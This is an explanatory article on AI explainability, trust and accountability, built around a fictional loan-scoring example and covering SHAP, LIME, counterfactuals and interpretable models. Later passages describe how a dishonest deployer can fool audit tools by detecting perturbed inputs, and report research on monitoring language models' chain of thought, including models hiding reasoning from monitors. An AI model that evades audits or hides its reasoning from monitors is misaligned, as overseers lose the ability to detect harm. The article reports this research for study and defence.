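# Explainability, trust, data quality and accountability in AI decisions

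## What do explainability, trust and accountability mean for an AI decision?

Explainability is the degree to which someone can give a particular person the reasons for an AI system's output in a form that person can use. It matters because banks, employers, hospitals and public agencies now use AI systems to help decide who gets a loan, an interview, a treatment or a benefit. Governments and standards bodies list explainability among the qualities of "trustworthy AI", usually alongside accountability. Accountability is an identifiable party's duty to explain and justify a decision to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. Researchers disagree about whether a decision must be explainable to deserve trust, partly because they use the same words for different things.

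"AI system" is a broad term. In its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, defines it to include any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. That covers both a chatbot and a credit-scoring formula that fits on one line. The formula is much easier to start with.

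### From past cases to a decision

Suppose a lender keeps records of several thousand old loans. Each record shows what the lender knew when the person applied and whether the person later repaid. A training program searches for a set of weights that, applied to those facts, gives high totals to the people who repaid and low totals to the people who defaulted. The resulting weights are the model, and "learning" here means only the search for them. The program gives unpaid debts a negative weight because people with unpaid debts defaulted more often in the old records, so nobody has to tell it that debts are a bad sign.

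The lender in the running example is fictional, and so are its numbers. Its model computes a score S:

S = 200 + 10I − 80D + 5A

I is the applicant's monthly income in hundreds of euros, D the number of unpaid debts on file, and A the number of years with the present bank. An extra €100 a month adds 10 points. One unpaid debt takes away 80 points, which would take an extra €800 of monthly income or sixteen more years at the same bank to offset.

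The lender turns a score into a decision by applying a threshold, approving anyone who scores 500 or more. Managers chose that number, typically by weighing two kinds of mistake: approving people who will default and refusing people who would have repaid. A lower threshold leads to more of the first and fewer of the second. The applicant in the example earns €2,800 a month, has one unpaid debt on file and has been with her bank for six years. Her score is 200 + 280 − 80 + 30 = 430, so the lender refuses her.

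If the managers had set the threshold at 425, she would have got the loan with the same model and the same score. A full explanation of the refusal therefore has to cover the weights, the threshold and the data on file, any of which could be wrong. Data quality means how accurate, complete, current, representative and relevant the data are for the decision.

The lender here is the deployer, the organisation that uses an AI system to make or support decisions. The applicant is the affected person, the one the decision is about, and she probably has no technical training. There may also be a loan officer who sees the score and has some power to overrule it.

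This lender's model is interpretable, meaning that a person can follow its whole calculation. A black-box model is one whose calculation is too complex to follow or is kept secret by its owner, so even this short formula is a black box to an applicant who can't see it. *What explainable AI is, why it matters*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, lists linear regression and decision trees among the interpretable models and deep neural networks among the opaque ones. Engineers use separate tools to explain an opaque model's output afterwards, but these explanations may not be faithful, meaning that they may not correctly describe what made the system produce that output.

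An interpretable model can still leave someone without an explanation, because interpretability is a property of the model and explainability always depends on the audience. If the applicant has never seen algebra, she will learn very little from being sent the formula.

### Trusting, relying and deserving trust

Trust here means an attitude, a person's willingness to depend on a system or an organisation without checking everything it does. Ferrario and Loi (2022), writing about medical AI, use a closely related idea they call "trust as anti-monitoring". Trustworthiness consists of the properties that make the system or organisation deserve trust. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the output, whatever one feels about it.

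Trusting a score is different from relying on it. A loan officer who distrusts an AI's score may still follow it because his manager counts the overrides. A colleague may say in a survey that she trusts the score, then recheck every file by hand. The lender should want appropriate reliance from both, which means following the score when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong, but neither officer's attitude guarantees that.

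The philosopher Annette Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), distinguished trust from reliance differently. She argued that trusting someone means depending on their good will, while relying on them may mean depending only on their habits, fears or self-interest. People who learn that someone has poisoned food on the local shop's shelves may have to keep buying there, but they now rely on the security guard and on the shopkeeper's concern for profit. Kant's neighbours reportedly set their clocks by his regular walks. If he had overslept, he would have disappointed them but not betrayed them, because betrayal requires trust.

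If Baier is right that trust depends on good will, the applicant can rely on a scoring formula but can trust only people, because the formula has no good will.

Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, acknowledge Baier's distinction but still speak of trust in a machine, because people treat AI systems as if they had intentions. By their definition, a person trusts a model when she believes it will keep to a particular "contract" and accepts being vulnerable to what it does. If she sees no risk, there is no trust. The contract has to be specified, since a model might keep one, such as "the score is correct", and break another, such as "the score does not discriminate by race". A model is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it is capable of keeping it.

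The most useful part of their account is the idea of warranted trust, which is trust caused by the model's trustworthiness. The test is to make the model worse or better and see whether the trust changes. In their example, a well-funded team may build both a good model and a polished interface. If a user's confidence comes from the interface, it will stay the same however bad the model becomes, so it was unwarranted from the start. Similarly, if someone secretly scrambled the weights in the lender's formula and the loan officer felt just as sure of the scores, his confidence never depended on the model's quality, even when the model was good. Raising trust is therefore a poor goal in itself, as Jacovi and colleagues also say. They want people to distrust a model that cannot fulfil its contract.

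The definition fits the loan officer better than it fits the applicant. The officer risks making a bad loan and, at least in principle, chooses to take that risk. The applicant risks losing a loan she deserves or paying too much for it, and the paper counts applicants as trusting only "if they have a choice as to whether to use the AI model". Someone who needs credit has hardly any such choice when every bank uses a score, so she is vulnerable without having agreed to be. She needs to know whether the system deserves to be relied on and what she can do if it doesn't, and she can't determine either from how much she trusts it.

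Much writing on the subject blurs these distinctions. *What explainable AI is, why it matters* states that trust is built on understanding, and that people who understand a system's logic are more likely to follow its recommendations. The second claim is a prediction about reliance that experiments can test, but it doesn't address whether the recommendations are good.

### The model, the lender or the regulator

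People who say they trust "the AI" may mean different things. *The Many Facets of Trust in AI* (2022) sorts the research literature by who trusts, what they trust, on what basis, for what purpose and why, and finds that publications differ on all of these. In the case of the refused loan, the officer may trust the model to rank applicants sensibly. The applicant may trust the lender to keep its files in order and to review the decision if she complains. Both may trust a regulator to have inspected the lender. Different evidence would justify each kind of trust: repayment figures for the model, the handling of past complaints for the lender, and, for the regulator, its powers and how often it uses them.

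Purves, Sturm and Madock, in *What to Trust When We Trust Artificial Intelligence* (2024), argue that the right object of trust is the institution. They think earlier accounts must either reserve trustworthiness for full agents, which makes "trustworthy AI" nonsense, or reduce it to reliability, which makes a good hammer trustworthy too. They instead treat an AI system as part of the organisation around it. Such a system is trustworthy if it is competent at its task and responds to the morally important facts of the situation, and there is public evidence of both.

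This suits the loan case rather well, because the lender's staff can take account of the dispute over the debt on file, which the formula cannot register. Jacovi and colleagues instead exclude trust in a developer from their theory. They treat it as indirect trust between people, and they think their test for whether trust is warranted does not apply to it. This keeps the theory simple, but it leaves out most of the applicant's basis for trust, since she will never see the model tested.

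Accountability needs an identifiable party for the same reason. Nobody can question or fine a formula. A decision can also be explainable without anyone being accountable for it, or the reverse. The lender could print the formula on every refusal letter but give no one the job of answering complaints. Or it could use a black box and still have a named manager who must defend each refusal before a supervisor with the power to punish, though the manager would struggle to explain the refusals.

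### Explainability in the official lists

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a voluntary framework for managing AI risk in January 2023. Its chapter *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* names seven characteristics of a trustworthy system. Five are validity and reliability (the system does its intended job and keeps doing it), safety, security against attacks and mishaps, privacy protection, and fairness, which includes keeping harmful bias in check. The other two, which NIST lists separately, are "accountable and transparent" and "explainable and interpretable". NIST treats validity and reliability as a necessary condition and draws it as the base under the others. It draws "accountable and transparent" as a column beside them because it bears on them all. NIST gives no such special position to the remaining characteristics, which include "explainable and interpretable".

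NIST also separates these terms more finely than most writers do. Transparency concerns what happened in the system, explainability concerns how the system reached a decision, and interpretability concerns why it did so and what the output means to the person using it. For the refused applicant, the "what" is that an automated score of 430 fell short of 500. The "how" is the scoring formula. The "why" might be that her income was too low to outweigh an unpaid debt, which this lender takes as a sign of future trouble repaying. The definition of explainability at the start of this section covers both the "how" and the "why", since an applicant is likely to need some of each.

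The European Union's expert group on AI issued its own guidelines in 2019, again with seven requirements. In Jacovi and colleagues' account, explainability comes under transparency, in both a technical form and a form adapted to the user, while accountability is a separate requirement that includes audits and redress. *Keep Trusting*, a philosophical paper on trust in AI, describes the guidelines as an inspiration for the European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI Act.

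One of the five principles in the OECD's recommendation, which is not legally binding, covers both transparency and explainability. Under this principle, organisations should give plain information about the data, factors and logic behind an output so that the people affected can understand it, but only "where feasible and useful". They should also give people harmed by an output the information they need to challenge it, and that qualification does not apply here. Both provisions are subject to context and the state of the art.

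| | NIST, 2023 | EU expert group, 2019 | OECD, 2019, revised 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items on the list | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| Explainability stands with | interpretability | transparency | transparency |
| Accountability stands with | transparency | nothing else | nothing else |
| Data records or data quality come under | accountable and transparent | privacy and data governance | accountability; also transparency and explainability |
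| Redress or challenge comes under | accountable and transparent | accountability | transparency and explainability |

All of these bodies separate accountability from explainability, and none treats an explanation as enough. NIST points out that a transparent system may still be inaccurate or unfair, and that an organisation may have to give up some accuracy for a model people can interpret. It says the right balance depends on the values at stake in each case. The last row of the table, which matters most to the applicant, shows that only the OECD puts her ability to challenge the result under the same heading as her explanation. Purves and colleagues have a more basic complaint, that such lists come with no account of why meeting the criteria should make anything trustworthy.

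NIST is revising its AI risk framework. RiskTemplate's *NIST AI RMF 1.1* (2026), a compliance blog post from March, traces the revision to the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 and reports that version 1.1 had not come out. NIST's web page for the *AI Risk Management Framework* still says that version 1.0 "is being revised". The agency continues to build on the existing version, and its August announcement of a draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), cites the risk framework as the reason for having such tests. NIST's general page on AI, last modified on 30 September 2026, has a new title, *Super intelligence*, but lists the risk framework under its old name.

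The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, also uses the new term "super intelligence". Its framework for bank examiners (OCC, 2026) covers banks' use of super intelligence, including in credit decisions. The framework's sixteen components include governance and accountability, data governance, documentation and auditability, and reporting and transparency. None of the sixteen has explainability in its heading, though examiners may well encounter the subject under one of them.

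### Transparency or a good track record

NIST puts reliability at the base of its diagram, but many researchers would start elsewhere. In *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2025) screened 235 papers that use the word "trustworthiness" from the 2018 to 2025 proceedings of two AI ethics conferences, AIES and FAccT, and kept the 43 that examine the concept in some depth. They found seven conceptions of trustworthiness, with a "fundamental tension" between two of them. Some researchers ground trustworthiness in being able to see how a system works, while others ground it in demonstrated reliability, however opaque the system is.

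Of the 43 papers, 21 mention transparency as a dimension of trustworthiness, 12 mention accountability, 12 mention explainability, and 3 mention reliability. These counts reflect where the papers were published more than how much each dimension matters. FAccT stands for Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency, so researchers who publish there could hardly avoid those words, and engineers who test systems for reliability mostly publish elsewhere. The counts do show how far a research community can depart from an official framework on the same subject, since the papers rarely mention reliability, which NIST calls a necessary condition of trustworthiness.

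Mehrotra and colleagues also found researchers confusing trust, which is an attitude, with trustworthiness, which is a property of the system. Many of the papers measure trustworthiness by asking people to rate a system, which captures trust, or by counting how often they go along with it, which captures reliance. The reviewers found no explicit attempt to verify or validate the measure in 34 of the 43 papers.

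The two schools would ask the fictional lender for different information. Someone who puts transparency first would want the formula and the threshold, and could then immediately dispute the 80 points for a debt. Someone who puts reliability first would learn little from the formula and would ask how many of the people who scored above 500 repaid. They would also want to know how many of those who scored below 500 would have repaid, but the lender cannot know this because it never lent to them.

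## How is an AI decision explained, and is the explanation true?

The refused applicant scored 430 and needed 500. To tell her why, the lender can show her the formula, calculate how much each fact in her file contributed to her score, or name a change that would have got her the loan. If a language model made the decision, the lender can also pass on the reasons the model wrote. These methods give different answers about the same refusal, and several can be correct at once.

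A faithful explanation accurately describes how the system reached its decision, but the information the system used may be false. If a model took 80 points off someone's score for an unpaid debt, an explanation that says so is faithful even if the debt belongs to someone else with the same name.

### Reading the model directly

With an interpretable model, the explanation is the calculation the model used to reach its decision, so nobody has to check whether the two match. For the refused applicant, the calculation is 200 + 280 − 80 + 30 = 430.

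Machine learning can produce models short enough to fit on a card. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives a five-line table for predicting whether someone will be arrested within three years of leaving prison. Being 18 to 24 at release adds a point, two or more earlier arrests add another, and being 40 or over subtracts one. A total of 2 points corresponds to a 73.1% risk of arrest, and 0 points to a 26.9% risk. An algorithm chose the lines and points from data, though the result looks like the scoring sheets that doctors have long written by hand.

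This only works while the model stays short. Rudin cites the old estimate that people can handle about seven items at once, plus or minus two. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, point out that users can't be expected to understand a prediction when hundreds or thousands of inputs contribute to it, even if they can inspect every weight.

Even with the lender's short formula, working out which facts lowered the applicant's score requires comparing her with someone. Her income added 280 points to her score, by far the largest number in the calculation. But she earns slightly less than the lender's average applicant, so compared with that average, her income counted against her.

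### Dividing the score among the inputs

Feature attribution makes that comparison explicit by giving each input a share of the difference between this output and a reference output. Say the lender's average applicant earns €3,000 a month, has 0.25 unpaid debts and has been with the same bank for eight years. Those averages give a score of 200 + 300 − 20 + 40 = 520, 90 points more than the refused applicant got. For a formula that only adds terms, each input's share is its weight multiplied by the difference between her value and the average.

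| Input | Applicant | Average | Points per unit | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly income, in hundreds of euros | 28 | 30 | +10 | −20 |
| Unpaid debts | 1 | 0.25 | −80 | −60 |
| Years with the bank | 6 | 8 | +5 | −10 |
| Total | | | | −90 |

Two-thirds of the gap comes from the debt, although the shares would change if the lender compared her with a different group of people.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, derive this rule as a special case of a method they call SHAP, which also covers models whose inputs combine in complicated ways. SHAP uses Shapley values, which come from cooperative game theory, where they divide the winnings of a team among players who contributed unequally. Here the inputs are the players. Start with the average applicant's file and replace its values with the refused applicant's, one at a time,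 noting how far the score moves at each step. The size of a step can depend on which values have already changed, so the method averages over every possible order. The share φᵢ of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

In this formula, n is the number of inputs and S is a group of inputs that leaves out i. The term v(S) is the score when the inputs in S have the applicant's own values and the rest have average ones, and the sum runs over every S. The right-hand bracket is the change in the score when i is added to S. The left-hand bracket is the proportion of orders in which exactly the group S comes before i. With three inputs, income comes first in a third of the orders, after debt alone in a sixth, after years alone in a sixth, and last in a third. Income changes the lender's score by −20 every time, so its share is −20.

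The averaging matters when inputs interact. Suppose the lender changes its model to subtract another 30 points from anyone who has at least one unpaid debt and earns less than €3,000. The applicant now scores 400, which is 120 below the average. If income changes before debt, income lowers her score by 20 points and debt then lowers it by 90. If debt changes first, it lowers her score by 60 points and income then lowers it by 50. Each happens in half of the orders, so income gets −35, debt gets −75, and years stay at −10. The method splits the extra penalty evenly between the two facts that triggered it, which is a reasonable convention, though the model itself contains no such split.

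(Filling in average values keeps the arithmetic short. Lundberg and Lee's own definition averages the model's output over all the values that the missing inputs might take. The two come to the same thing for a linear formula whose inputs vary independently.)

Lundberg and Lee defend the convention by proving that only Shapley values meet three conditions. The reference output and the shares must add up to the model's actual output, and a missing input must get no share. The shares must also be consistent, meaning that if a model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before in every combination, that input's share must not fall. Exact calculation quickly becomes impractical as inputs are added, because n inputs can form 2ⁿ groups. Three inputs form 8 groups and thirty form more than a billion, so software usually estimates the values from a sample.

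But the theorem doesn't guarantee that the shares answer the applicant's question. The formula subtracts 80 points for a debt, so paying hers off would raise her score to 510 and get her the loan. The table shows a reduction of only 60 points because it compares her with someone who has a quarter of a debt. Although every number in the table is correct, she may wrongly conclude from it that paying off the debt would raise her score only to 490 and she would still be refused.

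She could correct the mistake by looking up the weight if she had the formula, but she couldn't do that with a black box, where the mistake could also be larger. For example, a model might give the same points for six years with a bank as for eight, but 70 points more for seven. Her six years would then get a share of zero compared with the average applicant, even though one more year would get her the loan.

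### Imitating the model near one case

A year before SHAP, Ribeiro and colleagues published a different kind of attribution called LIME, for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". It works by running the model and doesn't need access to its internals. Suppose the lender has replaced its formula with a black box. To explain the refusal, LIME makes many altered copies of the applicant's file, with different incomes, debts and years, and runs the black box on each. It then fits a short linear formula to the results, counting errors more heavily the more closely a copy resembles her file, and gives the formula's weights as the explanation.

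In symbols, LIME looks through a family of simple formulas for the g that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

L adds up the squared differences between the outputs of the black box f and the imitation g for each copy, multiplying each by the copy's closeness π to the original. Ω penalizes complexity, often by capping the number of inputs the explanation may include. Closeness is exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between the copy and the original, and σ sets how quickly closeness falls as D grows.

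On the lender's original formula, LIME would roughly recover the weights 10, −80 and 5, which the formula already gives. It is more useful when the model is nonlinear, for example if the black box adds 10 points for every €100 of income up to €4,000 and nothing beyond that. LIME would then give income a large weight for the applicant on €2,800 and a weight of zero for someone on €6,000. Both weights are accurate for applicants with similar incomes, but neither describes the whole model. Ribeiro and colleagues call this local accuracy "local fidelity" and aim only for that. For someone on €3,900, the weight would be between 0 and 10, depending on σ.

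The paper's best example of what LIME can do is a program that sorted online messages into those about Christianity and those about atheism. It got 94% of its test messages right. LIME showed that it was relying on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. The explanation exposed a fault that the accuracy figure did not show. It helped because the person reading it was an engineer who, unlike a loan applicant, could tell that the words were irrelevant and could repair the training data.

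LIME draws its copies at random, so two runs can give different explanations of the same refusal. Ribeiro and colleagues thought the method "fairly robust" to this noise because it gives little weight to copies very different from the applicant's file. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues, however, that the sampling introduces uncertainty that users should not overlook. More sampling also cannot help if the model is strongly non-linear even close to the applicant's file, because no linear formula describes it faithfully there. Ribeiro and colleagues accept this, and suggest measuring how well the formula matches the model on the copies and showing users that figure with the explanation.

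LIME and SHAP are more closely related than they look. Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME's way of weighting the altered copies of a file breaks at least one of their conditions, and they worked out the weighting that makes the same kind of fit produce Shapley values. Their version, Kernel SHAP, therefore also depends on running the model on altered copies, which later turned out to be a weakness.

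### Finding a change that reverses the decision

Both methods give the applicant a list of numbers. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) questions whether such lists suit people without technical training, partly because local imitations can vary widely in the importance they give to a variable, even when the model has only one variable. It proposes a plainer statement: the model returned this score because certain facts had these values, and it would have returned a specific different score if those facts had had specific other values and everything else had stayed the same.

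The lender would have approved the refused applicant with no unpaid debt, which would have raised her score to 510, or with €700 more monthly income, which would have raised it to exactly 500. She would also have qualified after twenty years with the bank instead of six, or with a combination of changes, such as €200 more a month and ten more years with the bank. These statements are all true at once, so it is a mistake to ask for *the* counterfactual explanation of a refusal.

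To choose among them, a program searches for the nearest file that gets the other decision, so somebody first has to define "nearest". The scoring formula doesn't determine whether clearing a debt is a bigger change than earning another €700 a month. If distance is the number of facts that change, the debt, the income and the twenty years all tie. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* recommends no single measure, but it suggests considering what the person can change, and often giving her several varied counterfactuals instead of one theoretically ideal one. The choice matters because a lender could truthfully mention only the income and leave out the debt, which might be an error she could dispute.

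The nearest file may also be one that could not exist. The smallest reduction in debts that brings the applicant to 500 is 0.875, which would leave her with an eighth of an unpaid debt. A programmer can fix that by restricting the search to whole numbers of debts. The problem is harder to fix for photographs. Changes that people can barely see will make an image classifier switch to a different label, and researchers find these "adversarial perturbations" with much the same search. The 2017 paper classes them as counterfactuals. They seem to arise because the altered picture falls slightly outside the range of real pictures, so the paper treats being possible as at least as important for a counterfactual as being close to the original case.

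Counterfactuals have an advantage in faithfulness because they don't describe the model's inner workings, and anyone who can run the model can check one by changing the file and rerunning the model. Rudin still doubts that counterfactuals are enough for high-stakes decisions by black boxes. She argues that what counts as a minimal change can differ from person to person and depend on circumstances that the database doesn't record.

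### Explanations that misdescribe the model

Rudin mainly criticizes the practice of building a second, simple model to explain a black box. She argues that such an explanation must be wrong somewhere, because if it always matched the black box, there would be no need for the black box. An explanation that agrees with the black box in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and the reader can't tell which cases those are.

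An explanation can also match a model's outputs well and still be wrong about the reasons for them. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial score that many US courts consult on bail and parole. The news organisation ProPublica built a linear model of COMPAS scores that included race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems not to be linear. A linear imitation can capture the effects of age and criminal history badly, and then give weight to race because race is correlated with them. COMPAS itself might not use race. It could still be unfair, since a score can harm one group more than another without taking race as an input. But nobody can tell from an imitation which inputs a secret model uses, and Rudin would rather call such imitations "summaries of predictions".

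Other explanations contain too little information to be right or wrong about the reasons for a decision. A saliency map highlights the parts of a picture that most affected an image classifier's output, but it doesn't show how the classifier used them. Rudin shows two nearly identical maps for the same photograph of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute".

Her argument that explanations must be wrong applies only to explanations that stand in for the whole model. "With no debt the score would have been 510" can be exactly true of a black box because it describes so little of the model's behaviour. Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, require an explanation to be both complete, meaning that it describes the model's behaviour accurately, and easy to understand.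 They also report that the field still has no standard way of evaluating explainability, so people who compare methods may not be measuring the same thing.

So far the errors have been honest ones. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, showed how a dishonest company could produce false explanations on purpose. They imagined a company that wants to use a discriminatory model and must let regulators run it, though not look inside. The regulators check it with LIME or SHAP. Both tools work by feeding the model altered files, and altered files look odd. LIME's random noise might create an applicant with 0.4 debts, or one who has been with her bank for minus one year. The company can therefore train a detector to tell real files from altered ones, and wrap its model in a simple rule:

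- if the file looks real, use the discriminatory model;
- if the file looks altered, use a harmless model that ignores race and gender.

Real people get the discriminatory decisions, while the explanation tool mostly sees the harmless model and describes that.

Slack and colleagues tried this on three datasets: 6,172 criminal defendants in Florida, 1,994 US communities with their crime rates, and 1,000 German credit applicants. Their discriminatory models used only race or, for the credit applicants, gender. For the German data, the harmless model used the loan rate as a percentage of income, the sort of reason a regulator would expect to see. The detector was an off-the-shelf classifier. Slack and colleagues report that the standard versions of LIME and SHAP did not flag the sensitive attribute as important for any test case.

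Researchers have since worked on defences, and *SHLIME* (2025) tries to stop this same attack. But a regulator might not need a better explanation tool. The disguised model still has to discriminate on real files, and in these experiments one group never got the favourable outcome. Counting the real decisions by race or gender would have exposed it. The attack works against an inspector who studies explanations of single decisions and never checks the totals.

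### Doing without the black box

Rudin argues that people making high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models from the start instead of explaining black boxes. She calls it a myth that simple models are generally less accurate, which is the usual objection. She finds that simple and complicated methods often perform about equally well when the data are properly prepared and consist of meaningful columns, such as age, income or number of past arrests.

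COMPAS is again her main example. It takes more than 130 factors. Against it she sets a complete model that another algorithm, CORELS, found in data from Broward County, Florida. It predicts an arrest within two years if the person is

- a man aged 18 to 20, or
- aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, or
- anyone with more than three earlier offences,

and otherwise predicts no arrest. On the Broward County data, the two models have similar rates of both kinds of error. The short one is also harder to get wrong in use. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, the chance that a form with 130 entries contains at least one mistake is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%. Rudin reports that typing errors in COMPAS have sometimes decided whether a person got bail.

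She adds that interpretability can improve accuracy. On a project to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The larger gains came from reading the results, correcting false assumptions about the data and trying again. Algorithms are usually compared on a fixed dataset, so those comparisons don't measure these gains.

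The argument for putting accuracy first draws on different data. Lundberg and Lee observe that on large modern datasets, the most accurate models are often ones that even experts struggle to interpret. For a similar reason, Ribeiro and colleagues designed LIME to work on any model. If a black box does make fewer mistakes, refusing to use it also harms people. Some applicants who would have repaid their loans will be turned down, and a clear explanation of the error will do little to help them.

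The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Rudin grants that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision, where she hopes to build in only "some forms of interpretability". Defenders of black boxes mostly have pictures, text and very large datasets in mind, and nobody has a five-line table that can read an X-ray or answer a letter. For a loan decision based on a few dozen meaningful facts, Rudin has the better case. Her evidence that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is rare comes largely from projects she worked on in criminal justice, healthcare, energy and finance, so it is strongest for similar problems.

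A company can measure whether a black box performs better than an interpretable model, and Rudin suggests making companies do so. Under her stronger proposal, nobody could deploy a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performed equally well. Her weaker proposal would only require organisations to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Even this would change the argument about the lender's black box, because the lender would have to say how many wrong decisions the model's complexity prevents.

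One practical obstacle to interpretable models is that finding the best short model is a hard computing problem. CORELS minimises the proportion of people it misclassifies plus a penalty λ for each rule, so with λ = 0.01 an extra rule has to reduce the error by at least one percentage point to be worth including. It solved the Florida problem in under a minute, but only by using special techniques to skip most of the possible rule lists. Interpretable models also take more of an expert's time, and many organisations have nobody trained to build them. Rudin thinks the extra time is justified when a flawed model could keep someone in prison. It is also difficult to charge for a model that customers can copy by hand, and she sees no way around this obstacle except through policy.

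### Asking a language model for its reasons

None of these methods helps much in explaining how a large language model judged a long document. But a language model can write out its own reasons, and many current models produce a "chain of thought", a passage of working, before they answer. This is easier to read than a table of Shapley values. For example, if the lender gives the applicant's file to such a model, it might write that she has an unpaid debt and that the lender should therefore refuse her.

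The model's stated reason can also mislead more easily, because it is more text from the same model, and nothing in how the model works forces that text to match what produced the decision. The model might have written the same sentence if the person's surname or street had determined the outcome.

Researchers can test for this by planting an influence and checking whether the written reasoning reveals it. Guan, Wang and colleagues call these intervention tests in the OpenAI paper *Monitoring Monitorability* and include them in a larger suite. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) uses six tests from that suite. In one, the researchers add a hint about the answer to a difficult science question. In others, they give the model a reason to answer wrongly on purpose or suggest a mistaken moral judgement. A second AI system, the monitor, then reads the reasoning without seeing the final answer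 and tries to identify the influence. The lender could do the same by adding a note to some files saying that the branch manager would prefer a refusal. If refusals rose but the written reasons still mentioned only debts, the reasons would be unfaithful.

These tests measure "monitorability", meaning how well a reader can identify specific things about a model's behaviour, such as whether it will cause harm. This is a weaker requirement than faithfulness, because a passage of reasoning can reveal a planted hint and still be a poor account of how the model reached its answer. Even so, Guan and colleagues describe reading the chain of thought as an effective way to catch misbehaviour in today's models, but warn that it may be fragile and could stop working as training methods change and models grow.

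Evidence from 2026 is mixed. OpenAI tested whether models could control their written reasoning when told to, and found them surprisingly bad at it. OpenAI saw this as good news, because a model that can't shape its reasoning on request may also be unable to disguise it from a monitor. Larger models had somewhat more control, but models had less control after further training beyond the initial stage and when given more time to think.

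OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) is less reassuring. Wang and colleagues studied how well models can control their written reasoning and how much they can work out without writing anything down, which matters because unwritten reasoning can't be read. They found that this second ability improves as the underlying model gets better at predicting text, which is what developers are trying to achieve, and that some changes of architecture improve it too. They also found that reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, can increase control over written reasoning. This is in tension with OpenAI's earlier finding, since reinforcement learning is a common part of later training. Wang and colleagues conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more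 intelligent.

*Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, a LessWrong post by draganover (2026), gathers further evidence that better text prediction goes together with more unwritten reasoning. The link between control and monitoring is less settled. *The First Few Tokens Matter* compared the two across 12 models and found that the relationship changed with the kind of control and the test, and Wang and colleagues call their two measures imperfect proxies. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, written for the UK's AI Security Institute, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

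Developers may be able to make a model's written reasoning easier to monitor. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its written reasoning helps predict its output. Bakker and Anwar tried it on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, in one case because earlier training had taught the model to hide things from a monitor. Monitoring improved in all three. The method needs no human labels, and it uses no monitor, so it doesn't directly teach a model how to evade one. But reasoning can predict an answer well without having produced it. For example, the method could reward text that merely announces a refusal in advance, although Bakker and Anwar report that the reasoning became more relevant to the final answer.

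The lender can check a single stated reason without waiting for this research. It can delete the debt from the applicant's file and run the language model again many times, because the answers vary from run to run. If the model refuses her just as often, the debt did not decide the matter on its own, regardless of the explanation the model wrote.

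## Must a decision be explainable to deserve trust?

A lender that cannot explain its model's decisions may still be able to show that they are usually right. Philosophers disagree about whether that is enough to deserve trust, partly because they draw on different examples. Those who think accuracy is enough have mostly written about medicine, where a patient wants above all to get better, while those who also want explanations tend to write about employers, lenders and public agencies, whose rules people have to live under.

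### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it relieves pain, and researchers are still unsure how lithium steadies mood. The philosopher Alex John London cites medicine's long experience with such treatments to argue against requiring explanations from AI systems. As Mattioli and Pelillo (2026) summarise his view in *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences*, medicine often succeeds without good causal models by relying on tested associations, so accuracy should come before explanation. Requiring explanations could make systems perform worse and delay some that would help patients.

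A convincing explanation can also do harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to smaller operations because they thought that removing as much tissue as possible would make breast cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that this clear explanation was false and that patients had undergone a more drastic operation than they needed.

But the comparison with drugs covers only part of what a black box leaves unexplained. A doctor who can't say how aspirin works can still say she prescribed it because the patient is in pain and aspirin relieves pain. With a black box, she may not know which facts about the patient led to the recommendation. London replies that experienced doctors also often judge individual patients by associations they can't spell out.

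Some critics have called the preference for interpretable models a "lethal prejudice", because a less accurate model can lead to deaths. *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* replies that clinicians may prefer an interpretable system to a more accurate black box, which gives designers a reason to build interpretable systems. This point is practical but fair, since an accurate system doesn't help patients if doctors ignore it.

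Durán and Jongsma (2021) argue in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* that a doctor is justified in believing an output she can't explain if it came from a process that gives trustworthy results most of the time. They call this theory "computational reliabilism". Their example is an imaginary program that calculates chemotherapy doses. For evidence that it is reliable, developers can compare its results with known solutions and experimental data, and check that the results don't merely reflect an arbitrary feature of the model. They can also look at how earlier implementations fared and ask experts to judge the program.

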